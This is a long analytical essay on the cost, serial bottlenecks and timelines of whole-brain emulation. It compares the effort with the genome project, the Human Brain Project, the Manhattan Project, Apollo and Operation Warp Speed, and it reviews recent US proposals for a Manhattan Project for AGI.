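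In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on corrections that people had already made to a map of a male fly's nervous system. The model could deliver 90 percent of the value of one proofreading task for 20 percent of the cost. The software also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons automatically, which saved about four years of one person's work and raised the share of connections in the finished map by 1.3 percentage points.

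E11 Bio, the nonprofit where Payne works, wants to avoid most proofreading by making each neuron produce its own combination of proteins. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 2^18, or about 262,000, possible labels, so software can match two fragments of the same cell even if the images between them are damaged. In December 2024, Payne predicted that this would cut the cost of a mouse connectome a hundredfold within five years, though he was describing his own organization's product. Researchers deliver the labels with viruses, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best virus given through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of a brain's cells. Cells must also make the proteins while they are alive, so a person who wanted an emulation would first have to let engineered viruses infect their whole brain.

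### The price of a neuron

Cost per neuron combines the costs of scanning, tracing and proofreading. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on small animals costs about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary that accompanies the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. These work out to about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.16 for the human. Schons sets the human threshold at one cent per neuron because he assumes a budget of $1 billion.

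The summary projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030. The price took 38 years to fall from $16,500 to $100, halving about every five years. To fall from $100 in 2024 to $1 in 2030, it would have to halve about every eleven months. PATHFINDER's reported gain makes this conceivable for proofreading, but the other costs would have to fall nearly as fast. The cost per neuron also varies by species. Schons puts the cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, ten times the full cost of a fly neuron, because rodent neurons are bigger and have more branches.

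Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars if software does almost all the proofreading, and later ones to cost tens of millions because the microscopes would already be paid for. Multiplying by a thousand, he gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome. The memo's estimate of $4 billion for a scan is far lower because it covers only the imaging and assumes faster microscopes than anyone has built for this purpose. The cost of the Manhattan Project falls between the two figures, so whether a human map would fit such a budget depends mostly on one untested instrument and on how tracing software develops over the next few years.

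### The steps that have to wait

The main serial step is learning enough about how neurons function to predict a neuron's function from a scan. Researchers can do this with living animals, by recording their neurons and then mapping the same brain, or with neurons grown in dishes. For the dish method, the memo describes hypothetical experiments in which researchers would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it in a known way, then preserve it and read out its molecules. This would destroy the neuron, so each experiment would show its state at only one moment.

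A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many the task needs. A bigger budget would allow larger batches, but it can't shorten the one to three months that human neurons grown from stem cells take to mature. Researchers can't list every plausible rule in advance and test them all in one batch, so the results of each batch determine what to try in the next. Ten rounds of three months each would take two and a half years at any budget.

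The record so far suggests that the work takes many rounds of trial and error. Schons describes how researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia campus in Virginia recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned the same fish. They succeeded after hundreds of attempts over about five years, at a cost of more than $10 million. Several teams working in parallel would probably have got through the mistakes sooner, but each would have had to learn the same techniques by practice.

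The next step would be to scan at least one whole mouse brain and build a working model from it. Scanning a human brain destroys it, so researchers would want to find out first whether the scan collects everything the model needs. If the model failed, they would have to work out whether they had missed a molecule, lost too many fine branches or written the wrong equations, and then scan another mouse. To check the slow update rules, they would also have to watch living mice for as long as the changes take, which may be weeks.

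A crash program would try to overlap these steps, as Groves did when he ordered construction before the first chain reaction. It could build the 16,000 microscopes before the mouse work was finished, at the risk that they would be the wrong kind. It could also stain for more proteins than anyone thought necessary, in case an important molecule had been overlooked, much as DuPont added extra fuel channels at Hanford. Each additional round of staining means imaging the whole brain again, so four rounds would take 64,000 microscope-years. Finishing the scan in one year would then require $16 billion of microscopes.

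Scanning a person's brain early would be a worse bet. Engineers could repair a design that failed at Oak Ridge, but a brain stained for the wrong molecules can't be recovered. Preserved tissue keeps, so a program could preserve a volunteer's brain and wait for the mouse results before processing it, but the chemical fixative might already have destroyed something important.

### How long it would take

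The memo estimates how fast emulation could go if AI systems far better than human scientists did all the thinking. Tracing would cost almost nothing, and the AI would design each experiment as well as possible. The remaining work would be growing neurons, testing on mice, building microscopes and scanning the human brain. The memo's most optimistic total is about six months, with $10 billion of equipment and everything working the first time, but it describes more than a year as more likely. The estimate is best read as a minimum, because it depends on mouse validation going well in cycles of about two months and leaves out any program that relies on human scientists, who would need time to understand each failure.

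Schons forecasts a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, assuming that humans do the research. The forecast depends on first emulating a fly or a larval fish, which he thinks would take three to eight years and about $100 million. He calls it optimistic, and allows for costs ten times higher and another ten years for the mouse. He expects AI to speed up parts of the work a great deal, but doesn't expect those gains to multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which are limited by the speed of chemical processes. His human emulation would be a generic one assembled from many people's data, so a copy of a particular person would come later.

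The memo's author, who broadly agrees with these dates, thinks they assume that investment stays near its present modest level. Spending on the scale of the AI industry would bring them forward, but the formula *S* + *P*/*n* suggests by how much. Suppose the serial work takes 12 years and the human scan takes 16,000 microscope-years:

| Microscopes | Purchase cost | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $1 billion | 16 years |
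| 16,000 | $4 billion | 13 years |
| 64,000 | $16 billion | 12 years 3 months |

The first extra $3 billion saves three years, and the next $12 billion saves nine months. After that, the only way to finish much sooner is to shorten the work that must be done in sequence. The most important part of that work is predicting a brain's activity from its structure and molecules, which Schons calls "surprisingly underexplored". Schons thinks that studies costing tens of millions of dollars, less than one percent of the cost of the scan they would inform, could show what data are needed to emulate a mammal's brain.

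### The Human Genome Project

Advocates of mapping brains often compare it to sequencing the human genome. Google Research compares its effort to map a small part of a mouse brain to the genome project's early days, when scientists spent years on a small portion of the genome while improving the technology. The National Institutes of Health is funding a similar effort to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

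The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. It finished in 2003, two years early, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Its progress could be measured by counting the letters read, and it set a limit of one error in 10,000 letters. By the end it had met that standard for about 99 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome. Other scientists filled the remaining gaps, mostly long repetitive stretches, in 2022.

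The project also started from a method that worked. Frederick Sanger had published his way of reading DNA in 1977, and the project's machines were largely faster, more automated versions of it. The price per finished letter fell from about $10 at the start to around nine cents by late 2002. The leaders started the project before sequencing was cheap, but put off most of the human sequencing until the price had fallen. They spent the early years on rough maps of the chromosomes and on the much smaller genomes of bacteria, yeast and the worm *C. elegans*. In 1998, eight years in, only a few percent of the human sequence was finished.

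The project then became more like a crash program. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a private company that would sequence the genome in three years. The Wellcome Trust doubled its funding for the British share of the public work, the public laboratories concentrated production in a few large centers, and they announced a rough draft in June 2000. More money sped up the work because a laboratory in Cambridge could read one stretch of DNA while one in St. Louis read another, without either needing the other's result. The money also went further than it would have in 1991, when each letter of DNA cost close to a hundred times as much to sequence.

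### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project started with a less measurable goal. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, led the proposal. *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* made the case for it in Scientific American before the EU chose the project for funding. The article said scientists could be running the first simulations of a human brain by the end of the decade if supercomputers became about a thousand times more powerful. It asked for up to €1 billion over ten years for a consortium of about 130 universities, and named funding as the likely main limit.

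Critics had already objected that nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion connections. The proposers agreed, and planned to find the rules by which a brain builds itself, such as which genes lead to which types of cell and how those types connect, and have a computer use them to generate most of the connections. They pointed to a model of a column of rat cortex containing tens of thousands of neurons. When they applied a simulated electrical pulse in 2008, activity spread through the column and oscillated, as it does in slices of living tissue, although nobody had programmed it to. This was evidence that rules can produce brain-like activity, but only weak evidence that the model computes what a rat's cortex computes, because many different networks oscillate.

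The Human Brain Project began in October 2013. In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter to the European Commission that more than 700 people eventually signed. They objected to the project's narrow focus on building a simulation from the bottom up, to a plan that dropped research on cognition from its core, and to a small group of leaders both setting the direction and receiving much of the money. They threatened to boycott the project if the Commission didn't address their complaints. A mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research center in Germany, reported in March 2015. It agreed with most of the criticism and blamed the project's leaders and the Commission for raising unrealistic expectations. The project replaced its three-person executive committee, brought cognitive neuroscience back and turned toward building shared tools.

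By its end in September 2023, the Human Brain Project had spent about €607 million, of which the EU paid about €406 million. It had produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of brain regions, computers whose chips imitate neurons, a public platform of data and software called EBRAINS, and personalized brain models that surgeons began testing in a clinical trial for planning epilepsy surgery. It had not produced a cell-level simulation of a human brain.

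Its shortfall doesn't prove that the original plan was impossible, since the project received less than it had asked for and changed direction after a year and a half. But the proposers also expected the first human simulations to become possible once supercomputers were powerful enough, and that assumption has since had a fair test. In 2024 the Fudan researchers had enough computing power to run as many simplified neurons as a human brain contains, but the result wasn't an emulation because the wiring between the neurons came from a coarse scan.

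### Which project each step resembles

The genome project could count its output, knew what accuracy was good enough, and had a working method to make cheaper. The Human Brain Project had no agreed test of success and needed rules that nobody had found. Its scientists couldn't even agree on which research belonged in it. Emulation combines both situations:

| Step | Closer precedent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
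| Imaging tissue | Genome | Volume is countable and the machines work independently |
| Tracing and proofreading | Genome, in its early years | The output is countable, but a human brain still costs far too much |
| Recording living mammals | Human Brain Project | More money buys recordings, but not of most of the brain |
| Predicting function from structure | Human Brain Project | The rules are unknown |
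| Validating a mouse model | Human Brain Project, for now | Researchers have no agreed test |

Comparing brain mapping to the genome project makes mapping look slightly easier than it is. The genome project counted a stretch of DNA as finished at one error in 10,000 letters, a standard that made sense because biologists knew roughly what they would use the sequence for. Nobody knows how many wrong connections an emulation can tolerate. Huang and colleagues could get 90 percent of the value of a proofreading task for a fifth of the cost, but whether a program should pay for the last tenth depends on how the finished model behaves. So even though mapping is the easiest part of the work to measure, only the serial steps can determine how accurate the map needs to be.

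Emulation researchers now also plan to measure the brain's connections, which improves on the Human Brain Project's method of generating them from rules. They still plan to infer how most of a mammal's neurons behave, using a method they will have to learn from a much smaller sample. If that method fails, a complete map of a human brain will give them better wiring than the Fudan team had, but they will have the same doubts about the equations for the neurons.

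The difference affects when to spend. For imaging and tracing, the genome project is a good argument for investing early in instruments and software and delaying the largest purchases until prices fall. A mouse connectome would fit that pattern. For the other parts, the Human Brain Project is a warning against setting a date for emulating a human brain before anyone has emulated a small one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* sets out a similar order. It estimates that emulating an animal with under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and it places a coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project, costing more than $10 billion, "in about a decade or more".

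## War as a condition of the Manhattan Project

A government would need a reason to hurry before spending more than $10 billion to get brain emulation a few years sooner. The Second World War gave the American government a reason to hurry with the atomic bomb, along with special legal powers, an army that had just learned to build on a huge scale, and scientists willing to drop their own research. The project couldn't have succeeded without some of these, while others only made it faster, and at least one solved a problem the war had caused.

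### What the war supplied

In 1942 money alone couldn't buy enough steel, copper or machine tools, because factories were already full of war orders. The government gave each war program a priority rating, and manufacturers had to favor orders with higher ratings. According to the Manhattan District's official history (1947), the project's general rating stayed level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. But from September 26, 1942, its staff could put the highest rating, AAA, on any order that needed it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (1965), Conant considered getting this rating one of the project's turning points. According to the official history, the project could not have succeeded without its priority. That is probably true of 1942, but the war had caused the shortages. In peacetime a government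 can usually get materials by paying more, and American law still allows priority ratings, which some people now want to use for AI.

The government could also take land quickly. According to *Basic Data on Land Acquisition, Hanford Engineer Works* (1943), a law of March 1942 let the Secretary of War buy or condemn any property. Schroeder's *Displacement at Hanford* recounts that on March 6, 1943, farmers in the valley chosen for the plutonium plant received letters telling them to leave within 30 days. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* says that about 1,500 residents were displaced and that the Army barred local tribes from land they had always used. A year after the letters went out, a memorandum in the War Department's *Hanford Engineer Works* reported that the government had bought 683 of about 2,000 tracts directly and gone to court for some 1,200 more. It had made partial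 payments on only 226 of those, so the Army could build first and settle the price later. Governments also condemn land in peacetime, so without the wartime law the project would probably still have got its sites, but some months later.

The Army was used to much larger jobs than the bomb. Before Groves took over the project, he had managed construction that employed a million men and cost $8 billion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *World War II along the Columbia River*. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), Groves recalls that the bomb project was expected to cost less than $100 million. The project needed an organization that could build enormous plants, but not necessarily an army at war, since DuPont, a private company, built and ran Hanford.

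Congress funded the bomb while almost none of its members knew what the money was for. Restricted Data reports that Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed a few of them in February 1944 and again that June. Critics would have had much to attack in an open debate, because the project ended up costing about $2 billion, some twenty times what Groves had been led to expect, and there was no working bomb until the last weeks of the war. The project might still have survived, since Congress later funded the moon landing in public.

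The war made scientists willing to join the project, which could not have succeeded without them. Several of the most important were refugees from fascist Europe. According to a Department of Energy history, Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt responsible for warning Americans that Germany might build a bomb first. Salaries alone would probably not have brought so many leading physicists to a fenced laboratory in the desert.

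The government was also the only customer, and it didn't compare the bomb's price with anything else. The K-25 diffusion plant alone cost about 25 times what the British had estimated in 1941 for a uranium plant. A buyer with a fixed budget would have canceled the plant, so the project depended on this condition.

Finally, the war set a deadline. A bomb finished in 1947 would have been too late to use, so it made sense to build full-scale plants without pilot versions first. Without a deadline, the United States would probably still have built a bomb, but later and more cheaply, perhaps with the centrifuges that the project abandoned.

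### The race with Germany

American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in the middle of 1942, when the government was deciding to move from research to production. That June Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium research in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German program, but assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. Wellerstein points out in Restricted Data that the warning also helped Compton's own project.

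Compton was right that the Germans understood the possibilities. But at about the same time, they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and nobody else was likely to succeed during the war. They kept a modest reactor research program and never turned it into an industrial one. Atomic Archive notes that the German work had foundered by mid-1942, although the Americans didn't learn this until much later.

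The evidence arrived gradually:

| Date | What the Allies concluded |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence decides that the German program is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | Groves agrees that a German weapon is unlikely, but won't treat this as final |
| February 1944 | Stimson tells members of Congress that the United States is probably in a race |
| June 1944 | Stimson describes the race in the past tense |
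| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, leading a scientific mission into occupied Europe, finds that Germany has no bomb and won't have one soon |
| Spring 1945 | The Allies seize the German scientists and materials |

Goudsmit later told a Senate hearing, as Time reported, that leading German physicists had thought such weapons were "a hundred years away". The British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. Transcripts in another post on Wellerstein's blog, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), show that they reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief. When Werner Heisenberg heard that the announcement hadn't mentioned uranium, he said, "Then it's got nothing to do with atoms".

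Work on the American bomb continued after the fear of a German one had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the laboratory once it was clear there was no race, the only scientist to do so. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test in New Mexico. By then the stated purpose had changed. Groves had written in April, in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), that the bomb should help win the war sooner and save American lives.

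The same memorandum claimed that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", a phrase that Arjun Makhijani calls puzzling, given why the project began. Groves's claim has some support. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, because if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from it. But the next month Bush told Roosevelt that the program's emphasis would change if they had Japan in mind, so the leaders evidently hadn't settled the question.

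### Programs driven by a believed rival

It was reasonable for Groves to continue in 1944. British agents had reported seeing no German bomb project, but one could have existed without their seeing it. Suppose officials value the harm of facing a German bomb without one of their own at $200 billion, and a $2 billion program would prevent all of it. The program is then worth paying for as long as the chance of a German bomb is above 1 percent. No spy's report in 1943 could have lowered officials' estimate of that chance below 1 percent. When the feared loss is large enough, almost any evidence about the rival can justify continuing.

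This calculation leaves out how rivals respond. The Soviet Union, an American ally, had restarted a small atomic program during the war, partly because of intelligence about British and American work. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash program. The United States had raced to build the bomb before Germany, which wasn't really competing, and its success started a race with the Soviet Union.

The calculation also leaves out that a project can acquire new reasons to exist. By the time Stimson described the race with Germany in the past tense, the government had nearly finished the plants, and using the bomb against Japan gave it a reason to complete them. In 1944 the general in charge of building the bomb also ran the intelligence effort to find out whether Germany had one. A government that starts a program out of fear should therefore decide in advance what evidence would make it stop,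 and ask someone who doesn't run the program to judge that evidence.

Fear of a rival is a weaker reason to spend on emulation than it was on the bomb. The first emulated workers would cost many times more than human ones, so finishing a few years after a rival would probably do limited harm. Even if the program were certain to win, spending $20 billion to avoid a $40 billion loss would make sense only if officials thought the rival had at least an even chance of success.

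### Apollo

The United States went to the moon without fighting a world war, but it was competing with the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in April 1961. Vice President Lyndon Johnson then asked for a goal that the United States could reach first. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that the country had an excellent chance of beating the Soviets to a crewed moon landing, because it required a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had. The Soviet lead would matter little if both countries had to build a new rocket. On May 25, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade.

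Apollo astronauts landed on the moon on July 20, 1969. Stine puts the program's cost at $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 fiscal years, more than four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Apollo took 2.2 percent of federal spending in its most expensive year, compared with 1 percent for the Manhattan Project in its peak year.

NASA moved quickly partly by having different companies build the stages of the Saturn V rocket and the spacecraft at the same time. It also saved time on testing. Von Braun's team had planned to add each live stage only after the one below it had worked in flight. In 1963 George Mueller, the head of NASA's crewed flight office, decided to test the whole rocket on its first flight. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967, and the third carried three astronauts around the moon in December 1968. The hurry also did harm. A fire during a ground test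 killed three astronauts in January 1967, and investigators found many faults in the design and workmanship of the spacecraft.

The Apollo program met several of the Manhattan Project's wartime conditions by other means. Kennedy gave Apollo the government's top priority rating for materials in 1962. NASA acquired land in Florida for the launch site through the Army Corps of Engineers and moved residents off it. Congress voted the money in public. The government was still the only customer, and the president had set a deadline, so anyone could check whether the program met it.

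Apollo, like the Manhattan Project, also raced a rival that had barely entered. Soviet leaders didn't formally commit to landing a person on the moon until August 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and their giant rocket failed on all four of its launches. But a prestige race only requires the public to believe that a rival is ahead. Kennedy told NASA's administrator in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and that beating the Soviets justified the money. Congress began cutting NASA's budget after 1966, and NASA canceled the last planned landings. The rivalry had supported a single achievement, and the program shrank once that achievement was within reach.

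### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to produce Covid-19 vaccines. The emergency was visible, but there was no enemy to beat. The government had committed about $18 billion by the end of 2020, or roughly $15 billion in 2008 dollars. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, led the program, with an army general, Gustave Perna, as its chief operating officer.

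Officials in Operation Warp Speed chose Covid-19 vaccines from six companies or partnerships, two for each of three technologies: messenger RNA, harmless viruses that carry a gene, and proteins made in a laboratory. The government paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running, and would throw away the doses of any vaccine that failed. This arrangement resembles the parallel methods of enriching uranium and was just as useful. Regulators authorized the two messenger RNA vaccines in December 2020 and one more in February 2021, while the other three were late or never received American authorization. Pfizer, which made one of the first two, took no federal money for development, but it had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked.

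Some steps in the Covid-19 vaccine trials could not be shortened. Volunteers received two shots three or four weeks apart, and regulators then wanted about two months of safety data. Production was also slower than planned. Companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, when the goal was 300 million.

COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly mainly because scientists had already solved the hardest problem. Work on related coronaviruses had shown them which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within about two days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, four months before Warp Speed began. By contrast, in 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments have since treated the search as urgent and spent billions of dollars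 on it, but there is still no approved HIV vaccine.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for haste | War and a feared German bomb | Prestige race with the Soviet Union | Pandemic |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | About $15 billion |
| From order to first success | 2 years 7 months | 8 years 2 months | 7 months |
| Main way of saving time | Building plants before the methods worked | Testing complete rockets at once | Making doses before trials ended |

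Apollo and Warp Speed suggest that a crash program does not need a war. In both cases, though, an event had made delay seem intolerable to the whole government, and engineers or scientists had a method they could scale up.

### The case against the Manhattan and Apollo models

*Technology policy and global warming* (Mowery, Nelson and Martin, 2010) argued against calls for a Manhattan or Apollo project on climate change. Federal agencies designed, paid for and managed those two programs to achieve one specific technical solution, and the government was effectively the only customer. Clean energy, by contrast, has to be adopted by many companies and households around the world, usually with their own money. They compare it with older equipment that works, and early versions tend to be expensive and unreliable. The technology improves over decades as people use it, so no single moment would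 mark a program's success.

The politics also differ, because replacing fossil fuels hurts established industries in a way that building the bomb and landing on the moon did not. Energy research budgets have risen when oil was expensive and fallen when it became cheap again, which discourages private investors.

Mowery and colleagues recommend three other models. American agricultural research spread money and decisions among the states, and sent advisers to teach farmers the results. The National Institutes of Health spends about 80 percent of its research budget outside its own laboratories, mostly on university science that companies later turn into treatments. In computing, the military paid high prices for early semiconductors, which helped new firms improve them, and often made suppliers share production knowledge with a second producer. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) made the argument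 more general in *Public R&D and social challenges*, writing that most present challenges need stable, long-term support, although programs with a definite mission can be valuable if their design fits the problem.

In a comment in *Technology Policy and Global Warming*, Hargadon (2010) agreed that the choice of historical model was critical. Spending on the scale that governments were considering could waste money, deter private investors, and commit governments to particular technologies too early.

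Many people who ask for a Manhattan Project on climate want only an effort of that size and urgency, so the argument about customers doesn't apply to them. Foss, in *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*, is more skeptical of missions than Mowery and colleagues. He agrees that Apollo was an engineering project with one customer and an obvious test of success. But he doubts that governments can direct research toward any goal whose solution depends on undiscovered knowledge. He also thinks people overrate missions because they remember the successful ones and can't see the discoveries that the money would have produced elsewhere.

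Warp Speed suggests modifying the rule about customers. Hundreds of millions of people had to decide whether to take the vaccine, but the government was at first the only American buyer and gave the doses away, so nobody compared prices. A crash program may need a single buyer more than a single user. Warp Speed is less useful for answering Foss's objection, because the program came after the main discoveries.

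How closely demand for brain emulation would resemble demand for the bomb depends on who wants it. A state that wanted copies of its best engineers would be a single customer for a definite product, as the United States was for the bomb. Doctors, drug companies and neuroscientists would want many different models, improved over decades, which is much more like demand in biomedical research.

### Emulation without a war

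No government has declared a program to emulate a human brain, but officials could still imagine a rival. Someone who read only the number of neurons in the Fudan model might wrongly conclude that China was close to copying a person. Compton's warning in 1942 rested on even less evidence.

Specialists are scarcer than money. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 emulation specialists worldwide. If all of them joined one country's program and brought everyone from neighboring fields, the 5,000 or so recruits would equal about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. They could lead a large staff of technicians, but they would also have to do the slow work of finding out how neurons behave, and training a new specialist takes years. Many would have little reason to leave their laboratories for a national program, because their present work already lets them pursue the same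 questions.

The current reasons for funding brain emulation are mostly medical and scientific. Zanichelli and colleagues mention understanding perception and memory, testing treatments for brain disorders more quickly, and possibly building AI systems that are easier to align with human values. Brain disorders cause enormous suffering every year, but there is no deadline after which a treatment would be useless. Governments usually meet this kind of need with steady grants, and the field's request for reliable long-term funding fits that pattern better than it fits a wartime budget.

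Forecasts such as Schons's "late 2040s" for a human emulation are guesses about when the work might finish, not about when anyone needs it. The small group that wants emulation for AI safety does have a real deadline, since an emulation would help them only if it arrived before AI systems had become too powerful to control. But nobody knows when that deadline falls, and most governments don't accept it as a reason to copy brains.

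A false report about a foreign program might be enough to start government spending on brain emulation, and so might an AI disaster that made governments distrust AI systems and look for another source of skilled mental work. Either one could bring money before the science was ready, as happened in the search for an HIV vaccine. The most useful event would be a rival country publicly demonstrating a mouse emulation that remembered what the animal had learned. It would frighten governments much as Sputnik did in 1957, and it would also prove that the method works in a mammal.

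## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI since 2024

Unlike brain emulation, artificial intelligence is already the subject of an international rivalry. Since 2024, several American writers and officials have warned that China might build AGI first, and some of them have called for a Manhattan Project to prevent it. Others have used the name for much smaller efforts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. He argued that huge numbers of AGI copies could then do AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and that whoever controlled the resulting systems would have a decisive military advantage. He also thought AI companies guarded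 their work so badly that China could steal it. In a chapter called "The Project", he predicted that the American government would therefore take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner didn't think a government project required nationalizing the AI companies, which might instead work with the Defense Department roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He expected the companies to combine their efforts, a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to vote trillions of dollars for chips and power. This was partly a forecast and partly advice, since he thought a government project would be safer than leaving advanced AI to startups.

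Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on the claim that AI would speed up AI research enormously. If researchers still had to wait for long experiments on scarce chips, AGI might make progress only a few times faster, and a lead of several months probably wouldn't decide a war. The government would then have much less reason to take over. His deadline hasn't passed, but at the end of 2026 private companies still owned and ran the leading American systems.

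### The recommendation of November 2024

The *2024 Report to Congress* from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommends that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. This is the first of the report's 32 recommendations. Congress created USCC in 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects American security. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

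The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second condition is stricter. A system that matched a competent adult at everything would meet only the first, and it might arrive years before a system that met both. Neither the definition nor the recommendation mentions brain emulation. A faithful emulation of one person would fail the second condition, because it would be no better than that person at anything, unless running it faster counted as being better.

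One of the commission's two specific proposals was for Congress to give the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally approves spending one year at a time, so a company that builds a data center for the government risks losing its customer before it has recovered the cost. Multiyear contracts would remove much of that risk.

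The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. American suppliers must fill orders rated DO before ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX before both. Suppose a factory can make 100 transformers a year. Power companies order 60, a military program orders 50 with a DO rating, and the AI program orders 70 with a DX rating. The AI program gets all 70, the military program gets 30, and the power companies get none.

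This is the modern equivalent of the AAA rating that Conant considered a turning point in 1942. Like that rating, it determines whose orders are filled first but doesn't increase the supply of transformers. It would also do little about the shortage of advanced chips, the scarcest component, because most of them come from factories in Taiwan, which American ratings don't bind directly.

The recommendation did not specify a budget, a deadline, a list of technical problems or the agency that would run the program. Groves had all of these within a few months of taking over the bomb project, although his budget was far too low. Congress has not created the program.

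The evidence for a race with China was thin. In the introduction to the same report, USCC wrote that China sought global dominance in several sectors, including artificial intelligence, aviation, batteries and robotics. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's judgment that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. This is good evidence of broad technological competition, but not of a Chinese program to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That is true of some past technologies, but it doesn't show that AGI is close or that a state program is the best way to get it. Much as Compton did in 1942, the commission inferred from a rival's general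 ability that it was pursuing a particular project.

### What the commission asked for next

The commission seems to have dropped its proposal for an AGI program a year later. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) made 28 recommendations, and The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that a new federal body for economic statecraft headed the list. The recommendation closest to a technological crash program concerned quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes a request for a broad initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI.

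The definition of AGI outlasted the program, and USCC's *Two Loops*, a research paper from March 2026, still cited it in a list of key concepts. But the paper was concerned with a different kind of competition. Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese manufacturers use these models and collect factory data that helps improve the next ones. Open models also need less computing power to deploy, so American limits on the chips used for training may not stop China from gaining an advantage this way. Competition over using AI widely has no end point, so an American program to reach AGI first would do little to counter China's gains.

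USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission proposed independent security reviews of Chinese open models before Americans use them in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also proposed that companies exporting advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales wouldn't take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary of the 30 recommendations mentions no program to build AGI.

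A change of leadership doesn't explain the shift, since Randall Schriver and Mike Kuiken, the chair and vice chair in 2026, were both commissioners when the whole commission approved the 2024 report. The commission may have thought more government money was unnecessary because private companies were by then spending so much on AI, or it may simply have moved on to that year's topics.

### Programs that borrowed the name

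In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright began to speak of AI as "Manhattan Project 2". His department runs the national laboratories that grew out of the original project, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. That April it listed 16 federal sites, including these two, where companies might build data centers. The government would act as a landlord, supplying land and perhaps faster permits, while the companies would pay for the buildings, own the chips and decide what to train.

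President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, signed on November 24, 2025, also compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Energy Department to build a shared platform of computers, scientific data and AI models for researchers, and to identify at least 20 scientific challenges for the platform to address. A White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes the mission as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories. The Energy Department announced the first awards in July 2026.

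Genesis has real institutions behind it, but it applies AI to many fields of science rather than being a crash program to build one thing. Its goals would still be worth pursuing if China pursued them too. The order also made the work depend on how much money Congress appropriated. Of the three federal programs Stine compared, Genesis most resembles energy research, which had several goals and no defined end point.

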